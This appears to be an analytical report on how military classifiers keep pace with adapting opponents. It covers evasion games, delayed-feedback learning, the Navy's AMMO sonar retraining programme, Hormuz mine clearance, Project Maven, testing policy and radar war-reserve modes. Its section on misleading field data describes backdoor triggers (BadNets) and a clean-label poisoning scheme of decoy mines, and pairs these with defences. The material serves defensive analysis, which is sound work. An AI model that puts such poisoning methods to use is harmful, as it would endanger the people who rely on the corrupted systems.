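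With a lag of two moves, the ship can end up two points to the left, two to the right, or back where it was. Against a single bomb, it would do best to give each place a probability of 1/3, but Isaacs shows that it can't keep doing this. It would have to move left or right with equal probability, then continue in the same direction with probability 2/3 and turn with probability 1/3. Suppose it has moved left and the bomber aims at that moment. The ship can reach the place two points to the right of its current position only by turning and then continuing. Since it turns with probability 1/3, it must always continue after a turn to give that place a probability of 1/3. A bomber that sees the ship turn therefore knows its next move, has only two places to choose from, and can hit with a probability of at least 1/2. The ship must instead use a slightly uneven distribution that it can maintain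 indefinitely.

The solution is for the ship to turn with some fixed probability x at every move and otherwise continue. The probabilities of the three places are then:

- two points further on: (1 − x)², since the ship must continue twice
- the same point: (1 − x)x + x² = x, since the second move must be opposite to the first
- two points back: x(1 − x), since the ship must turn and then continue

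The third probability is always smaller than the second. As x rises, the first probability falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting x = (1 − x)² gives x² − 3x + 1 = 0, whose root between 0 and 1 is x = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. The ship therefore turns with probability 0.382 and continues with probability 0.618. The three places then have probabilities of 0.382, 0.382 and 0.236, so no aim can hit with a probability above 0.382.

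This calculation proves only that the ship can keep the probability of a hit to 0.382. Proving that the bomber can get as close to 0.382 as it likes is far harder. Lester Dubins solved the problem in 1953, and Isaacs and Samuel Karlin solved it independently by another method. Ferguson's *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag* later gave explicit strategies for the bomber. No strategy guarantees exactly 0.382, because the bomber can always improve its chances slightly by being prepared to wait longer, but it never drops the bomb if it waits forever.

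Nobody has found the exact value for a lag of three moves. Ferguson showed that it lies between 0.284 and 0.294. Goodson (1983), in *Near-optimal Finite Solutions to the Three and Four Step Discrete Evasion Games*, reports that Joseph Bram narrowed the range to between 0.28423 and 0.28903, with a strategy in which the ship's chance of turning depends on how long it has gone straight. Lee and Lee (1990), in *The discrete evasion game with three‐move lag*, constructed a strategy of 400 conditional probabilities that they believed gave the best known upper bound. In 2020, Washburn still described the game as unsolved, though well approximated. For a lag of four moves, Goodson found a strategy that holds the bomber to 0.23734.

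| Lag in moves | Probability of a hit | If the ship knew when the bomber would aim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.382 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.284 to 0.289 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 to 0.237 | 0.2 |

The last column is one divided by the number of places the ship could reach, because a ship that knew the moment of aiming could make each place equally likely for that one bomb. The bomber can always get at least this chance of a hit by picking one of those places at random. The difference between the two columns is therefore what the bomber gains by keeping its timing secret.

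Most of the loss comes with the first move of lag, which halves the probability of a hit. Going from three moves to four lowers it by only about five percentage points. A bomber with a long lag therefore gains far more from eliminating it than from shortening it slightly. Lag is measured in the ship's moves, so a bomb that falls for one minute has a lag of one against a ship that can turn every minute and two against a ship that can turn every 30 seconds. Making the ship turn less often therefore helps the bomber as much as making the bomb fall faster.

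For classifiers, the bomber is the defender and the ship is the opponent. The ship's position is the current disguise, the bomb is a model under development, and the time it takes to fall is the update delay. A hit means the finished model matches the disguise in use when the defender deploys it. The ship's strategy suggests that an opponent facing a slow defender should change its disguise unpredictably, which doesn't require changing it every time.

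The number of disguises available at each move also matters. Ferguson also solved the two-move game on a honeycomb grid, where the ship can choose between three neighbouring points instead of two. The ship returns to the point it has just left with probability 0.172 and goes to each of the others with probability 0.414. The bomber hits with probability 0.172, less than half its probability on the line. In this case, one more option at each move helps the ship more than a third move of lag would on the line.

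The comparison fails in several respects. A bomb strikes a single point, but a classifier can recognise many disguises at once, including ones the opponent has given up. The bomber also chooses when to strike, whereas a defender uses a model every day and cares about its average performance. That average can be no higher than 0.382 against a ship that plays its best strategy with a lag of two, and may be lower. The ship must move every turn, at no cost, while an army can leave its trucks as they are and must pay to repaint them. The bomber always knows where the ship was when it aimed, but a defender may not notice a new disguise for weeks, and that delay adds to the lag on top of production time.

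The ship in this game needs no information about the bomber, but a real opponent also acts on late reports, because it takes time to discover that a disguise has stopped working. Ferguson and Shapley, in *Gleason's Game*, study a small game in which both sides have this problem. Two players take turns pushing a counter around a circle of three points. Each knows only where the counter was before the other's latest move, and one pays the other between 1 and 3 units according to where it stood. If the player whom the game favours uses only the latest report, the best rule just breaks even. With the last two reports, that player can guarantee an average gain of at least 0.013 units per move. The best possible strategy gains about 0.093 but depends on the whole history of the game, and no strategy with a limited memory is optimal. Old reports are useful because the other player's past choices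 depended on what that player did not know at the time, and the same is true of every earlier move.

### Learning from late reports

Late reports slow down a defender that uses a no-regret learning method, but in the long run it still does about as well as the best single model. Suppose both sides in the truck game choose once a week, and the report of each week's signature arrives three weeks late.

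The defender can then run four separate learning programs in rotation. The first chooses the model for weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second for weeks 2, 6, 10. The report on week 1 arrives by week 5, so each program can learn as if there were no delay, but from only a quarter of the experience. For a standard learning method, the bound on the total shortfall from the best single model grows with the square root of the number of rounds. Each program has a quarter of the rounds and so half the original bound, and the four bounds add up to twice the original. In general, an extra delay of d rounds multiplies the bound by √(d + 1).

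For two models whose results differ by at most 60 percentage points, the standard bound on the defender's total shortfall against the better model over n weeks is 60 × √(n ln 2 / 2). Over 100 weeks, this is an average of at most 3.5 points a week. The better model detects at least 60 percent of the trucks on average, whatever the opponent does, so the defender is guaranteed to detect about 56 percent. A three-week delay doubles the maximum shortfall to 7 points and lowers the guarantee to 53 percent. A 24-week delay raises the maximum shortfall to 18 points and lowers the guarantee to 42 percent.

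A cleverer method would not avoid this kind of growth, because the opponent could draw a signature at random and keep it for d + 1 weeks. The first report on that signature would arrive just as the opponent was about to draw again. Every choice the defender made would then be a guess, and a wrong guess could last for d + 1 weeks.

The shortfall per week still shrinks over time, so in the very long run the defender is guaranteed to detect 60 percent even with late reports. With a delay of d weeks, it needs d + 1 times as many weeks to come equally close. A defender with a three-week delay would need 400 weeks, nearly eight years, to match the guarantee that a defender without delay has after 100. The guarantee is also modest, because it compares the defender with a single model that never changes. If the opponent keeps each signature for months, a defender that retrains promptly can detect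 close to 90 percent, but the regret bound does not reflect this.

### Two illustrative calculations

How much of this a defender can achieve depends on whether the opponent waits for each fix before changing again. In the two calculations below, the numbers are invented, a model either works or does not, and each disguise is new.

In the first, the opponent reacts. The defender fields a model that works. The opponent needs A weeks, its adaptation time, to find a new disguise and apply it, and the model works until then. The defender needs D weeks, its update delay, to field a model that recognises the new disguise, and then the cycle starts again. Each cycle lasts A + D weeks, of which the model works for A, so

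share of time the model works = A / (A + D)

For an opponent with an adaptation time of six weeks, the results are:

| Update delay (D) | Share of time the model works |
|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 19% |
| 12 weeks | 33% |
| 6 weeks | 50% |
| 1 week | 86% |

The share of time a model works depends only on the ratio between the defender's update delay and the time the opponent takes to adapt. A defender with a delay of 26 weeks could raise its share from 19 to 32 percent by halving the delay or by making the opponent take twice as long to adapt, for instance by hiding which attacks the software guided. As with the bomber's lag, each week cut from the delay adds more when the delay is already short. Cutting it from 26 weeks to 25 adds less than one percentage point, while cutting it from two weeks to one adds eleven.

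In the second calculation, the opponent changes its disguise every T weeks whether or not the defender has caught up. After each change the model fails for D weeks and works for the remaining T − D, so

share of time the model works = 1 − D/T

If D is longer than T, every model arrives after the disguise it was made for has gone, and the share is zero. The FlipIt example is a special case in which updating every four weeks with instant production gives an average delay of two weeks, so the share is again 1 − 2/8, or 75 percent.

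An opponent that can change its disguise every 6 weeks does more damage by changing on that schedule than by waiting for each model update. With an update delay of 26 weeks, regular changes reduce the share of time the model works from 19 percent to zero, but the opponent has to change its disguise every 6 weeks instead of every 32. With a delay of one week, regular changes reduce the share only from 86 to 83 percent. An opponent that needs a lot of money or effort for each change may therefore prefer to keep a disguise until it stops working, if it can tell when that happens.

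The delay also varies from one change to the next, and this matters more in the second case. If the opponent changes every 8 weeks and the delay is always exactly 8 weeks, no model ever works. If the delay is 2 weeks for half of the changes and 14 for the rest, the average is still 8, but the model works for 6 of the 8 weeks after each change with the shorter delay and not at all after the others, or 37.5 percent of the time overall. A defender that can't keep up with every change can therefore still benefit from a faster update process for the simple ones.

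Both formulas assume that the whole fleet changes at once. Gradual change helps a defender with a short update delay and hurts one with a long delay. Suppose the reacting opponent spends two weeks finding a new pattern and four weeks painting its trucks at a steady rate, and that the update delay runs from the first painted truck. A defender with a one-week delay fields its new model when only a quarter of the fleet has been painted. On average, its models recognise 96 percent of the trucks on the road, compared with 86 percent if the whole fleet changes at once. With a 26-week delay, the figure is 14 percent instead of 19, because the painting is finished long before the new model arrives and the old model has been missing trucks since the second week.

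### Old evasions and retained training data

An opponent has a limited number of ideas, so it will sometimes return to one it has used before. This helps a defender that has kept its old training data and hurts one that hasn't.

Suppose that the opponent rotates through four paint schemes, using each for eight weeks, and that the update delay is 26 weeks. If the defender keeps all of its data and adds to it, the model recognises every truck from week 32 onwards, although by the second formula it should never work. Each scheme returns 32 weeks after it first appeared, and by then the defender has had a model that recognises it for six weeks. If the defender instead trains each model only on the latest scheme, the model for the first scheme is in service from week 26 until week 34, when the model for the second replaces it. It is therefore useful for only two of the eight weeks in which the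 first scheme is back on the road, and even that quarter of the time is due to a coincidence between the delay and the length of the rotation.

More generally, let r be the share of changes that return to a disguise the model already knows. Those changes cost the defender nothing. Against an opponent that changes every T weeks, the model works for the following share of the time, as long as D is no longer than T:

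1 − (1 − r) × D/T

If D is longer than T, the share is r instead of zero. Against an opponent that reacts to each fix, a return to a known disguise is a failed attempt. If the opponent needs another A weeks to try again, the share becomes

A / (A + (1 − r) × D)

If the adaptation time is 6 weeks, the update delay is 26 weeks and retained data causes half of the opponent's attempts to fail, the model works 32 percent of the time instead of 19 percent. Halving the update delay would give the same improvement.

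If the defender discards its old data, an opponent can reduce the share of time the model works by reusing old disguises. An opponent that still has the stencils and paint might bring back an old scheme in one week instead of six. With an update delay of 26 weeks, the model would work for one week in 27, or about 4 percent of the time. The defender would also pay repeatedly to retrain the model on the same disguises.

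Because of catastrophic forgetting, old data helps only if the defender keeps training new models on it. A model that covers more disguises may also be worse at detecting each one. In the truck game, the broad model detects 70 percent of both signatures. A defender that keeps switching between tuned models does better than this only if the right one is in service more than two-thirds of the time. Against an opponent that adapts in six weeks, the defender has to field the right model within three weeks of each change. A slower defender would do better to field the broad model and not update it.

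## The retraining cycle, stage by stage

The US Navy took far longer than that three-week limit in 2022. Retraining its underwater drones' models for new threats took 12 months, and loading a model onto the drones took another six, according to Domino Data Lab (2024), which supplies software for the job. That autumn the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) hired Domino and four other companies to shorten the process. Their programme, Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), is unusual because the participants have published times from before and after.

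### What the AMMO figures cover

Developers such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory build the classifiers, the trade news site ExecutiveBiz reported when the programme moved into production. The five companies supply supporting software. Domino's platform connects the developers with the other four companies' tools. Weights & Biases records training runs, Arize AI and Fiddler AI monitor how models perform, and Latent AI shrinks models to fit a drone's computer.

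In autumn 2023 the Navy tried the tools at an Integrated Battle Problem exercise. Crews collected sensor data, developers trained new models on a wider range of threats, and operators received the updated models. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reported a 97 percent cut in retraining time, from six months to a few days.

Other accounts give different numbers. Major Nick Ksiazek, who led the project at DIU, told Bloomberg that deployment time had fallen from six months to less than a week. Domino's 2024 announcement gave two weeks for deployment and two more for retraining. Domino Data Lab's undated customer page, *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, gives six days for each, as does the company's *Mean time to effect* (2026).

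| Who reports it | Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ksiazek, to Bloomberg | Deployment | 6 months | Under a week |
| Defense Daily | "Model updates" | 6 months | A few days |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Deployment | 6 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, June 2024 | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Deployment | 6 months | 6 days |
| Domino Data Lab, August 2026 | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days |

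Most of the disagreement comes from mixing retraining with deployment. Accounts that separate them say deployment used to take six months and retraining 12. Cutting six months by 97 percent leaves five and a half days, which fits both Ksiazek's figure and Domino's six days. The two weeks in the 2024 announcement doesn't fit, since it would be a cut of only 92 percent, and Domino has not explained the change. The 12-month figure comes only from Domino. Fiddler AI's *U.S. Navy PMS 408 Reduces ML Model Update Time by 97%* applies the percentage to retraining and deployment together, which would turn 18 months into about 16 days. If one stage follows the other, Domino's own figures give a total of 12 days or four weeks.

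Everyone who supplied a figure had a stake in the programme, and nobody has published which events marked the start and end of the measured period. Domino's customer page credits a Navy commander with a remark that the company's 2024 announcement credits to DIU's director, which suggests that nobody checked the page very carefully. It still seems likely that the retraining cycle shortened from many months to a few weeks or less, since DIU's officials and the company broadly agree on this.

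The figures almost certainly leave out the time it takes to notice a failure, because the organisers of an exercise know what they have put in the water. Suppose that an enemy needs 26 weeks to bring in a new mine after the Navy has caught up with the last one. Using the earlier formula for an opponent that reacts to each fix, the model works for the following share of the time:

| Retraining and deployment | If the Navy notices at once | If it takes 8 weeks to notice |
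|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 25% | 23% |
| 4 weeks | 87% | 68% |
| 12 days | 94% | 73% |

When the rest of the cycle is short, an eight-week delay in noticing the problem reduces performance by about 20 percentage points. Using one of Domino's two sets of figures instead of the other changes the result by five to seven points.

### Noticing a miss

Before AMMO, the Navy had no way to monitor its deployed models at scale, according to Domino's customer page. The programme's monitoring tools check whether new data differs from the training data. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai — AMMO*, Arize's software groups similar images so that developers can spot new targets sooner. Such grouping typically relies on a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. Images in which the network detects similar features get similar lists. If images of a new mine produce a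 cluster of lists far from any in the training data, a developer can open a few of those images to see what they show.

This works only if the drone has kept the images. A drone that saves only the pictures in which its model found something discards the images of mines it missed. Grouping also fails if the network can't distinguish the new mine from an ordinary rock, because the mine's images are then grouped with thousands of images of rocks.

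As a fallback, people can check a random sample of the image patches the model rejected. Suppose a survey produces 10,000 rejected patches, ten of which show a missed mine. A sailor would have to look at about 2,600 patches to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of the ten. At ten seconds each, that would take about seven hours, and the sailor could still fail to recognise the mine. DIU told Bloomberg that AI had let the Navy send ten fewer sailors on each mission and finish two days sooner. Random checks would reduce that saving.

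The Pentagon's manual for testing AI requires programme managers to detect and respond to changes in a fielded system's performance. But Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that the monthly reports the department's leaders now demand are mostly about new systems. Courtney recommends adding automatic checks on older systems.

### Recovering and labelling the data

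Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a submerged drone has to send data by sound. At 10 kilobits a second, a plausible rate for an acoustic link, 20 gigabytes of sonar data would take about six months to arrive. In practice, the drone surfaces to transmit its recordings or carries them back. This stage therefore takes as long as the mission and the drone's surfacing schedule require, and faster computers ashore don't shorten it.

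The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) is trying to reduce the wait. In 2026 it ran the *MCM Modernization Prize Challenge*, a competition for new mine-hunting systems, and asked for a continuous stream of data from the surface vessel to an operations centre. It also required competitors to share the sensor data they collected on mine-like objects during the tests, which gives the Navy more training data.

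Someone then has to label each image with what it shows. Sailors used to go through the drones' footage to separate fish traps from explosives, and labeling takes the same skill. An analyst can label a clear image in seconds, but an unclear one may require sending a diver or a second drone to the object, which takes hours and may be dangerous.

Labels also have to be consistent. Courtney says retraining breaks down when one service tries to use another's data, because their labelling conventions, file formats or access restrictions differ. AMMO's three contractor teams worked on one platform that controlled what each could see, which may have saved more time than any improvement in the training itself.

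When a new type of mine appears, the Navy has few examples of it. It might find three mines and have a dozen usable sonar images. It can get more images by recovering a mine, building replicas, placing them on different kinds of seabed and scanning them from many angles. DIU's competition used a site that the Navy had seeded with representative mine shapes. If the Navy has only a photograph or an intelligence report, it can still build a replica, but the model will learn any mistakes in it.

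### Training and testing

Training is probably the shortest stage. A modern graphics processor can retrain a small network on a few thousand sonar images in hours, so computing can't account for much of the 12 months that Domino says retraining used to take. Most of that time must have been spent waiting for data, moving files between organisations and arranging the work.

To check whether a retrained model has lost old skills, engineers run it on stored images of familiar mines. Suppose the new model finds only 80 percent of a certain type, down from a known 90 percent. Engineers need about 85 test images of that type to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the drop, if they accept a 5 percent risk of a false warning. Testing ten types on each of four kinds of seabed would therefore take 3,400 images, nearly eight times the number of mine-like objects in the public collection behind *Mine-JEPA*.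 Building such a test set could take years, but once it exists, a computer can run through it in minutes after every update.

The test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because developers who keep adjusting their models until the score improves end up choosing models that suit those particular images. The Pentagon's manual therefore requires the government to test on data independent of the contractor's training data, and the government has to keep finding more of it.

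The Navy has no stored set of images for the new mine, so every image used for testing is one that developers can't use for training. If the Navy has 20 images and holds back ten for testing, a model that finds the mine in nine of those ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from 56 percent to almost 100 percent. Narrowing that range requires more mines, replicas or time at sea, rather than more computers.

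Tests at sea take even longer. DIU's competition allowed nine weeks: two for fitting equipment, five for trials on the water and two for analysis. These were tests of whole vehicles, so a model update would need less time, but nine weeks is several times as long as AMMO's entire reported cycle. DIU also set a modest target for detecting mines on the seabed, preferring systems that classified at least 60 percent correctly with a false-alarm probability of no more than 40 percent.

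### Security approval and installation

Before software can run on a US military network, an official has to grant an authority to operate, a formal acceptance of its security risks. Courtney writes that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army requires another assessment when software moves from an office network to equipment in the field.

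AMMO's reported times would be impossible if every new model needed a full review, so the Navy probably approves the platform and then lets models pass through it without a full review of each one. Courtney recommends this kind of approval for another Pentagon system, and Domino says its platform operates in a government cloud that meets the accreditation rules for sensitive data. Approving the platform covers the security of the software but does not establish whether a model can find mines.

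The last stage is fitting the model to the drone. Defense Innovation Unit's *Latent AI — AMMO* lists three steps: optimising the model, quantising it and compiling it for the drone's hardware. Quantising stores the network's numbers less precisely. Using 8 bits per number instead of 32 cuts the model's memory use by three-quarters, but the rounding can move a borderline object's score across the alarm threshold. Engineers should therefore test the compressed version, because the drone will use that one.

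They may have to do this several times, because different sensors and processors can require different versions of the same update. The Navy has close to 90 Kingfish drones and 50 of the newer Lionfish, and it ordered 82 more Lionfish in November 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Navy orders more underwater drones as Iran attacks on Hormuz intensify*.

Sending the retrained model to the drone is now the easy part of the cycle. Domino writes that the Navy used to tie software updates to hardware maintenance, so a drone might wait until its next overhaul before it could recognise anything new. Separating updates from maintenance probably accounts for much of the fall from six months to six days.

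### Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz

The Navy's spending on the programme has grown quickly. DIU's original contracts with the five companies had a ceiling of $7.5 million. In April 2025 Domino won $16.5 million to continue the work with its partners. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) noted that the programme was expanding beyond mines.

A year later, during the war with Iran, the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million. Stone, reporting for Reuters in May 2026, linked the contract to Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz, where the software could help drones learn new types of mine in days. To illustrate what the software could do, Robinson, Domino's chief operating officer, said that the Navy could move drones from Russian mines to Iranian ones "in a week rather than a year". A Navy spokesman could not immediately comment.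 Domino has since said that the contract also expands the technology beyond mine-hunting, so the money was not only for Hormuz.

The clearance took about four months. In late August, Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, announced that his forces had cleared the established shipping lanes. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, reports that Cooper credited Navy divers, SEALs and air power. The Joint Maritime Information Center still warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes.

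*How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) relays a Financial Times account in which robotic boats and underwater craft searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar, and divers or other robots destroyed what they found. Neither article mentions AMMO or retraining. The Navy doesn't appear to have published how many mines its models found or missed, or whether it updated the models during the operation.

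The number of mines is uncertain. The International Maritime Organization said in June that about 80 lay in key shipping lanes, but the Financial Times found only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey ship in May. With so few known mines, measuring a classifier's recall would be hard even with full access to the Navy's records.

A model retrained on Iranian mines at the old pace of 18 months would have arrived more than a year after the clearance ended. A model retrained in four weeks could have been used for three-quarters of the operation. Cutting four weeks to 12 days would have added another 16 days of use, which is helpful but much less important than the cut from 18 months to four weeks.

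Once a mine is on the seabed, it can't change its shape, and the Navy can keep ships out of the area while it retrains its model to recognise the mine. The mine-layer loses the element of surprise when the retrained model is ready, but shipping lanes stay closed for weeks in the meantime. A country trying to block a strait may have laid the mines to cause that closure.

Iran can also adapt again by switching to another type of mine. On August 30, US forces struck launchers on Larak Island that they said were about to fire rockets carrying mines into the strait. Mines built for a rocket would probably differ in size and shape from those laid by boat, so a model trained on boat-laid mines might miss them. Designing a new mine may take years, but taking another type from a warehouse takes days, so how quickly Iran can adapt depends largely on what it had stored before the war.

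A mine-layer may gain more from variety than from speed. If Iran lays 80 identical mines, the Navy soon has plenty of examples. If it lays ten each of eight types, the Navy has at most ten real mines of each type for training and testing, and has to find some of them without the model's help. Iranian media have also reported the capture of a Remus 600, the drone on which the Navy's Kingfish is based. A captured model might let Iran choose mines that the model overlooks.

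### Project Maven's first days

Well before AMMO, the Pentagon had retrained a classifier in the field within days. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find and label objects in drone video, and its first models went to units fighting Islamic State that December. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, told Defense One that month that it was important to refine the algorithm during the first five days of a deployment because a new location could have more scrub, fewer buildings or different animals than the training video.

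Several of the stages that delay a navy's retraining hardly existed for Maven. Drones send video by radio as they film it. Analysts were already watching that video, so they could see when the software missed a truck and supply the right label. A sonar analyst may have to send a diver to find out what an object is.

Maven's early retraining also dealt mostly with ordinary differences between places rather than evasion. Shanahan's account is good evidence that a defender can adapt to new terrain within a week, but much weaker evidence about an opponent that studies each update and responds to it.

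### How much testing to cut

Commanders can shorten most stages by spending money or reorganising the work. Testing is harder to shorten because a test on too few examples gives unreliable results. It is also the easiest stage to skip when a commander is in a hurry.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, in its January 2023 version, requires further testing when an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon changes after its initial operational tests, including when the change comes from machine learning. Engineers must run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work, and must automate them where feasible. New ways of operating need additional tests. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only searches for mines, but it does cover a drone that uses a classifier to attack tanks.

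The department's leaders now want the retraining cycle to go faster. In a strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set the aim of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth listed testing, certification and authorities to operate among the "blockers" to remove, and created a monthly board with the power to waive non-statutory requirements. The board might be able to waive Directive 3000.09, which is policy and not law. Hegseth also wrote that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

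One of the memorandum's best-known targets is to get the latest AI models to the forces within 30 days of their public release. This has little to do with mine-hunting because the target concerns commercial models, while a sonar classifier is not publicly released and depends on the Navy's own data.

The Navy followed in July 2026 with a data and AI strategy built around Mean Time to Effect, the time from raw sensor data to a result in the field. Domino says the aim is to keep that time shorter than the adversary's. The measure could reward speed even when the classifier misses mines. A mine that the classifier never reports produces no result, so the miss will not count if the Navy averages only over completed cases.

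An update can be worth fielding before testing is complete. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of familiar mines and 30 percent of a new type. An update finds 90 percent of the new type, but there is a one in five chance that retraining has damaged it, so that it finds only 50 percent of the familiar ones. If half the mines in the area are new, the old model finds 60 percent overall, while the update finds 90 percent if it is sound and 70 percent if it is damaged. In this case the Navy should use the update immediately, since even a damaged version would find more mines than the old model.

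If only one mine in ten is new, the old model finds 84 percent. The update finds 90 percent if sound but 54 percent if damaged, for an average of just under 83, so it is better to test first. The two choices are equally good when about 12 percent of the mines are new. The Navy is unlikely to know that share when it has just found the first new mine.

Frequent updates create more chances for a damaged model to get through. Suppose again that one update in five is damaged, and that tests catch 95 percent of those. Each update then has a 1 percent chance of being damaged and passing the tests. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is 2 percent with two updates a year and 41 percent with weekly updates. But a weekly model is in service for only a week, so in both cases the Navy spends about 1 percent of its time with a damaged model. This favours speed only if the next update repairs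 the damage, and it may not, because developers often start each model from the last one and may pass the fault on.

A mine-hunting force has an easier option. It can run the old and new models together and raise an alarm if either flags a mine. Familiar mines are then no harder to find than before, and the new type becomes easier to find. This requires more computing on the drone and produces more false alarms for sailors to examine. The same arrangement would be dangerous on a drone that attacks without a person checking the target, because a false alarm could kill someone.

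Courtney proposes matching the length of testing to the risk. Office software would get an automated check within 72 hours, and tools such as intelligence aids would get a 15-day review when a second service adopts them. Autonomous weapons, targeting and combat systems would go through the full process. The same sonar model could belong in either of the last two groups, depending on its use. It looks like an intelligence aid if a sailor reviews its reports, but is closer to targeting if it directs a robot to destroy mines.

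He also finds that neither the Pentagon's manual nor the cybersecurity rules that Congress passed in December 2025 make attacks by a mock opponent a formal part of testing an AI model. Slower testing would not fix this, because a classifier might pass every test on unfamiliar seabeds and still fail against a mine designed to fool it. Adding mock attacks would lengthen the cycle, although a team that has already built them could rerun many of them automatically.

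### Misleading data from the field

Retraining on field data lets the opponent influence what the model learns. Researchers call deliberate attempts to corrupt training data "poisoning". Courtney quotes the US standards agency NIST, which lists poisoning among the main attacks on AI systems and considers the available defences weaker than the attacks.

Much of the research assumes an attacker who can alter both the data and its labels. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a street-sign classifier that worked normally, except that it classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A hacker or a disloyal contractor could hide a similar trigger in a mine classifier. A navy that only lays objects on the seabed can't write the labels, but it may be able to corrupt the classifier without doing so.

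Suppose an enemy sinks 95 concrete blocks shaped like one of its mines. The drones report the blocks, divers inspect them, and analysts correctly label them harmless. The Navy has also found five real mines of that shape. A model trained on all 100 learns that the shape means a mine 5 percent of the time. If the drones raise an alarm only when the probability is at least 20 percent, they will now ignore the shape, and the enemy can lay real mines that look like the blocks.

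No one has tampered with a file, and every label is true, so an audit of the data would find nothing wrong. The trick works because the defender retrains predictably, like the defender in the truck game who fielded a new model every Monday. It takes fewer planted objects when the collection is small. A hundred would be a negligible share of a billion ordinary photographs, but a large part of a sonar collection with a few hundred mine-like objects.

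A shorter cycle gives the Navy less time to investigate why so many concrete blocks have appeared. It also allows a quicker recovery, provided the Navy knows where each image came from. Courtney recommends that every model carry a record of its training data and earlier versions. With that record, engineers could remove everything collected near the blocks and retrain the model. They could also test each update on a collection of real mine images that the enemy has never influenced, which would immediately show that the model had stopped reporting objects shaped like the blocks.

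The simplest protection is to label objects by what they look like. If analysts label the concrete blocks as mine-like, the model will keep flagging them along with the real mines. Divers would then have to keep visiting the blocks, which would slow the clearance even though the classifier was working properly.

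## Behaviour held back until war

An enemy can keep important examples out of a defender's training data as well as plant misleading ones. Many radars and radios have a war reserve mode, which their owners don't use in peacetime so that nobody can record it. A radar in this mode might transmit on different frequencies or change the timing of its pulses. If the crew first uses the mode when fighting starts, opposing aircraft receive a signal that isn't in their data.

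Retraining faster doesn't help until the opponent reveals the behaviour it has held back. Suppose an enemy radar has either mode X or mode Y in reserve and has never used it. The defender's recordings are the same in both cases, so a given training method produces the same model, whether it takes a year or a second. The update delay begins only when a sensor first picks up the new signal, and by then the opponent has already made one move against a model that could not have been trained on it.

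Faster retraining shortens the time that reserved modes go unrecognised. Suppose an air-defence force has three reserved modes and switches to the next one whenever enemy aircraft learn to recognise the current one. Its radars go unrecognised for six weeks in total if each update takes two weeks, and for nine hours if each takes three hours. But an air raid may last only an hour or two, so even a three-hour update comes too late for the first aircraft to meet each mode. The force could instead use all three modes on the first night, which would make that night more dangerous for the aircraft but let the side flying them record all three modes at once.

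The defender can prepare a little by training on signals it thinks the radar's hardware could produce, or by having its aircraft flag anything unfamiliar. A flag works equally well for X and Y, although a new civilian radar would also set it off. The flag fails if the reserved mode imitates something harmless.

### The SA-20 that an F-35 did not identify

Twelve American F-35 fighters arrived at Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany on February 16, 2022, eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine. They patrolled NATO's eastern edge until May. Without crossing the border, they recorded signals from missile systems in Ukraine and in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the 388th Fighter Wing, described the flights in Air Force Times' *The USAF sent F-35s to defend NATO. Here's what it learned* (2023).

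The jets located and identified missile sites and passed the information to allies. But Andrle recalled that his jet did not identify an SA-20 (NATO's name for a version of the Russian S-300 air-defence system). He knew what it was, and intelligence reports placed an SA-20 there. He said it was operating, "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before". The F-35 flagged the object, and personnel updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. After that, according to Air Force Times, NATO aircraft could identify and locate the system.

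Andrle's "potentially" is important because an ordinary mode that the Americans had never recorded, or a mistake in the jet's data, would have looked the same from the cockpit. The public evidence is one officer's recollection, with no technical details, so the case shows that a known system can go unrecognised but doesn't prove that Russia had been saving a mode for war.

The Americans were also fortunate in two ways. They already knew from intelligence what the object was, so they noticed the error at once and had the correct label. Nobody was firing at them, so the free move did them no harm. If this was a reserved mode, Russia probably used it because of the war with Ukraine, and NATO recorded it without having to fight. A country may have to reveal a mode in one war that it was saving to surprise a different enemy. Russia may have held back other modes for a war with NATO, and listening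 in 2022 could not have ruled that out.

### Signal libraries and trained classifiers

An F-35 recognises radars using a mission data load, a set of files that control how its sensors search and what they look for. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) said in its fiscal 2020 report that the load supplies the parameters for identifying targets, including the signals of enemy and friendly radars. The US Reprogramming Laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida makes one load for each major region where the jets might operate, and another for testing and training.

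As an invented example, a signal library might list a radar that transmits between 9.0 and 9.2 gigahertz and sends a one-microsecond pulse every 500 microseconds. If a receiver measures 9.1 gigahertz and the same pulse pattern, it reports that radar. If the radar switches to 9.6 gigahertz and a pulse every 350 microseconds, the entry no longer matches. Real systems use more measurements and have to separate the pulses of many radars, but they have the same difficulty with a mode that is missing from the library.

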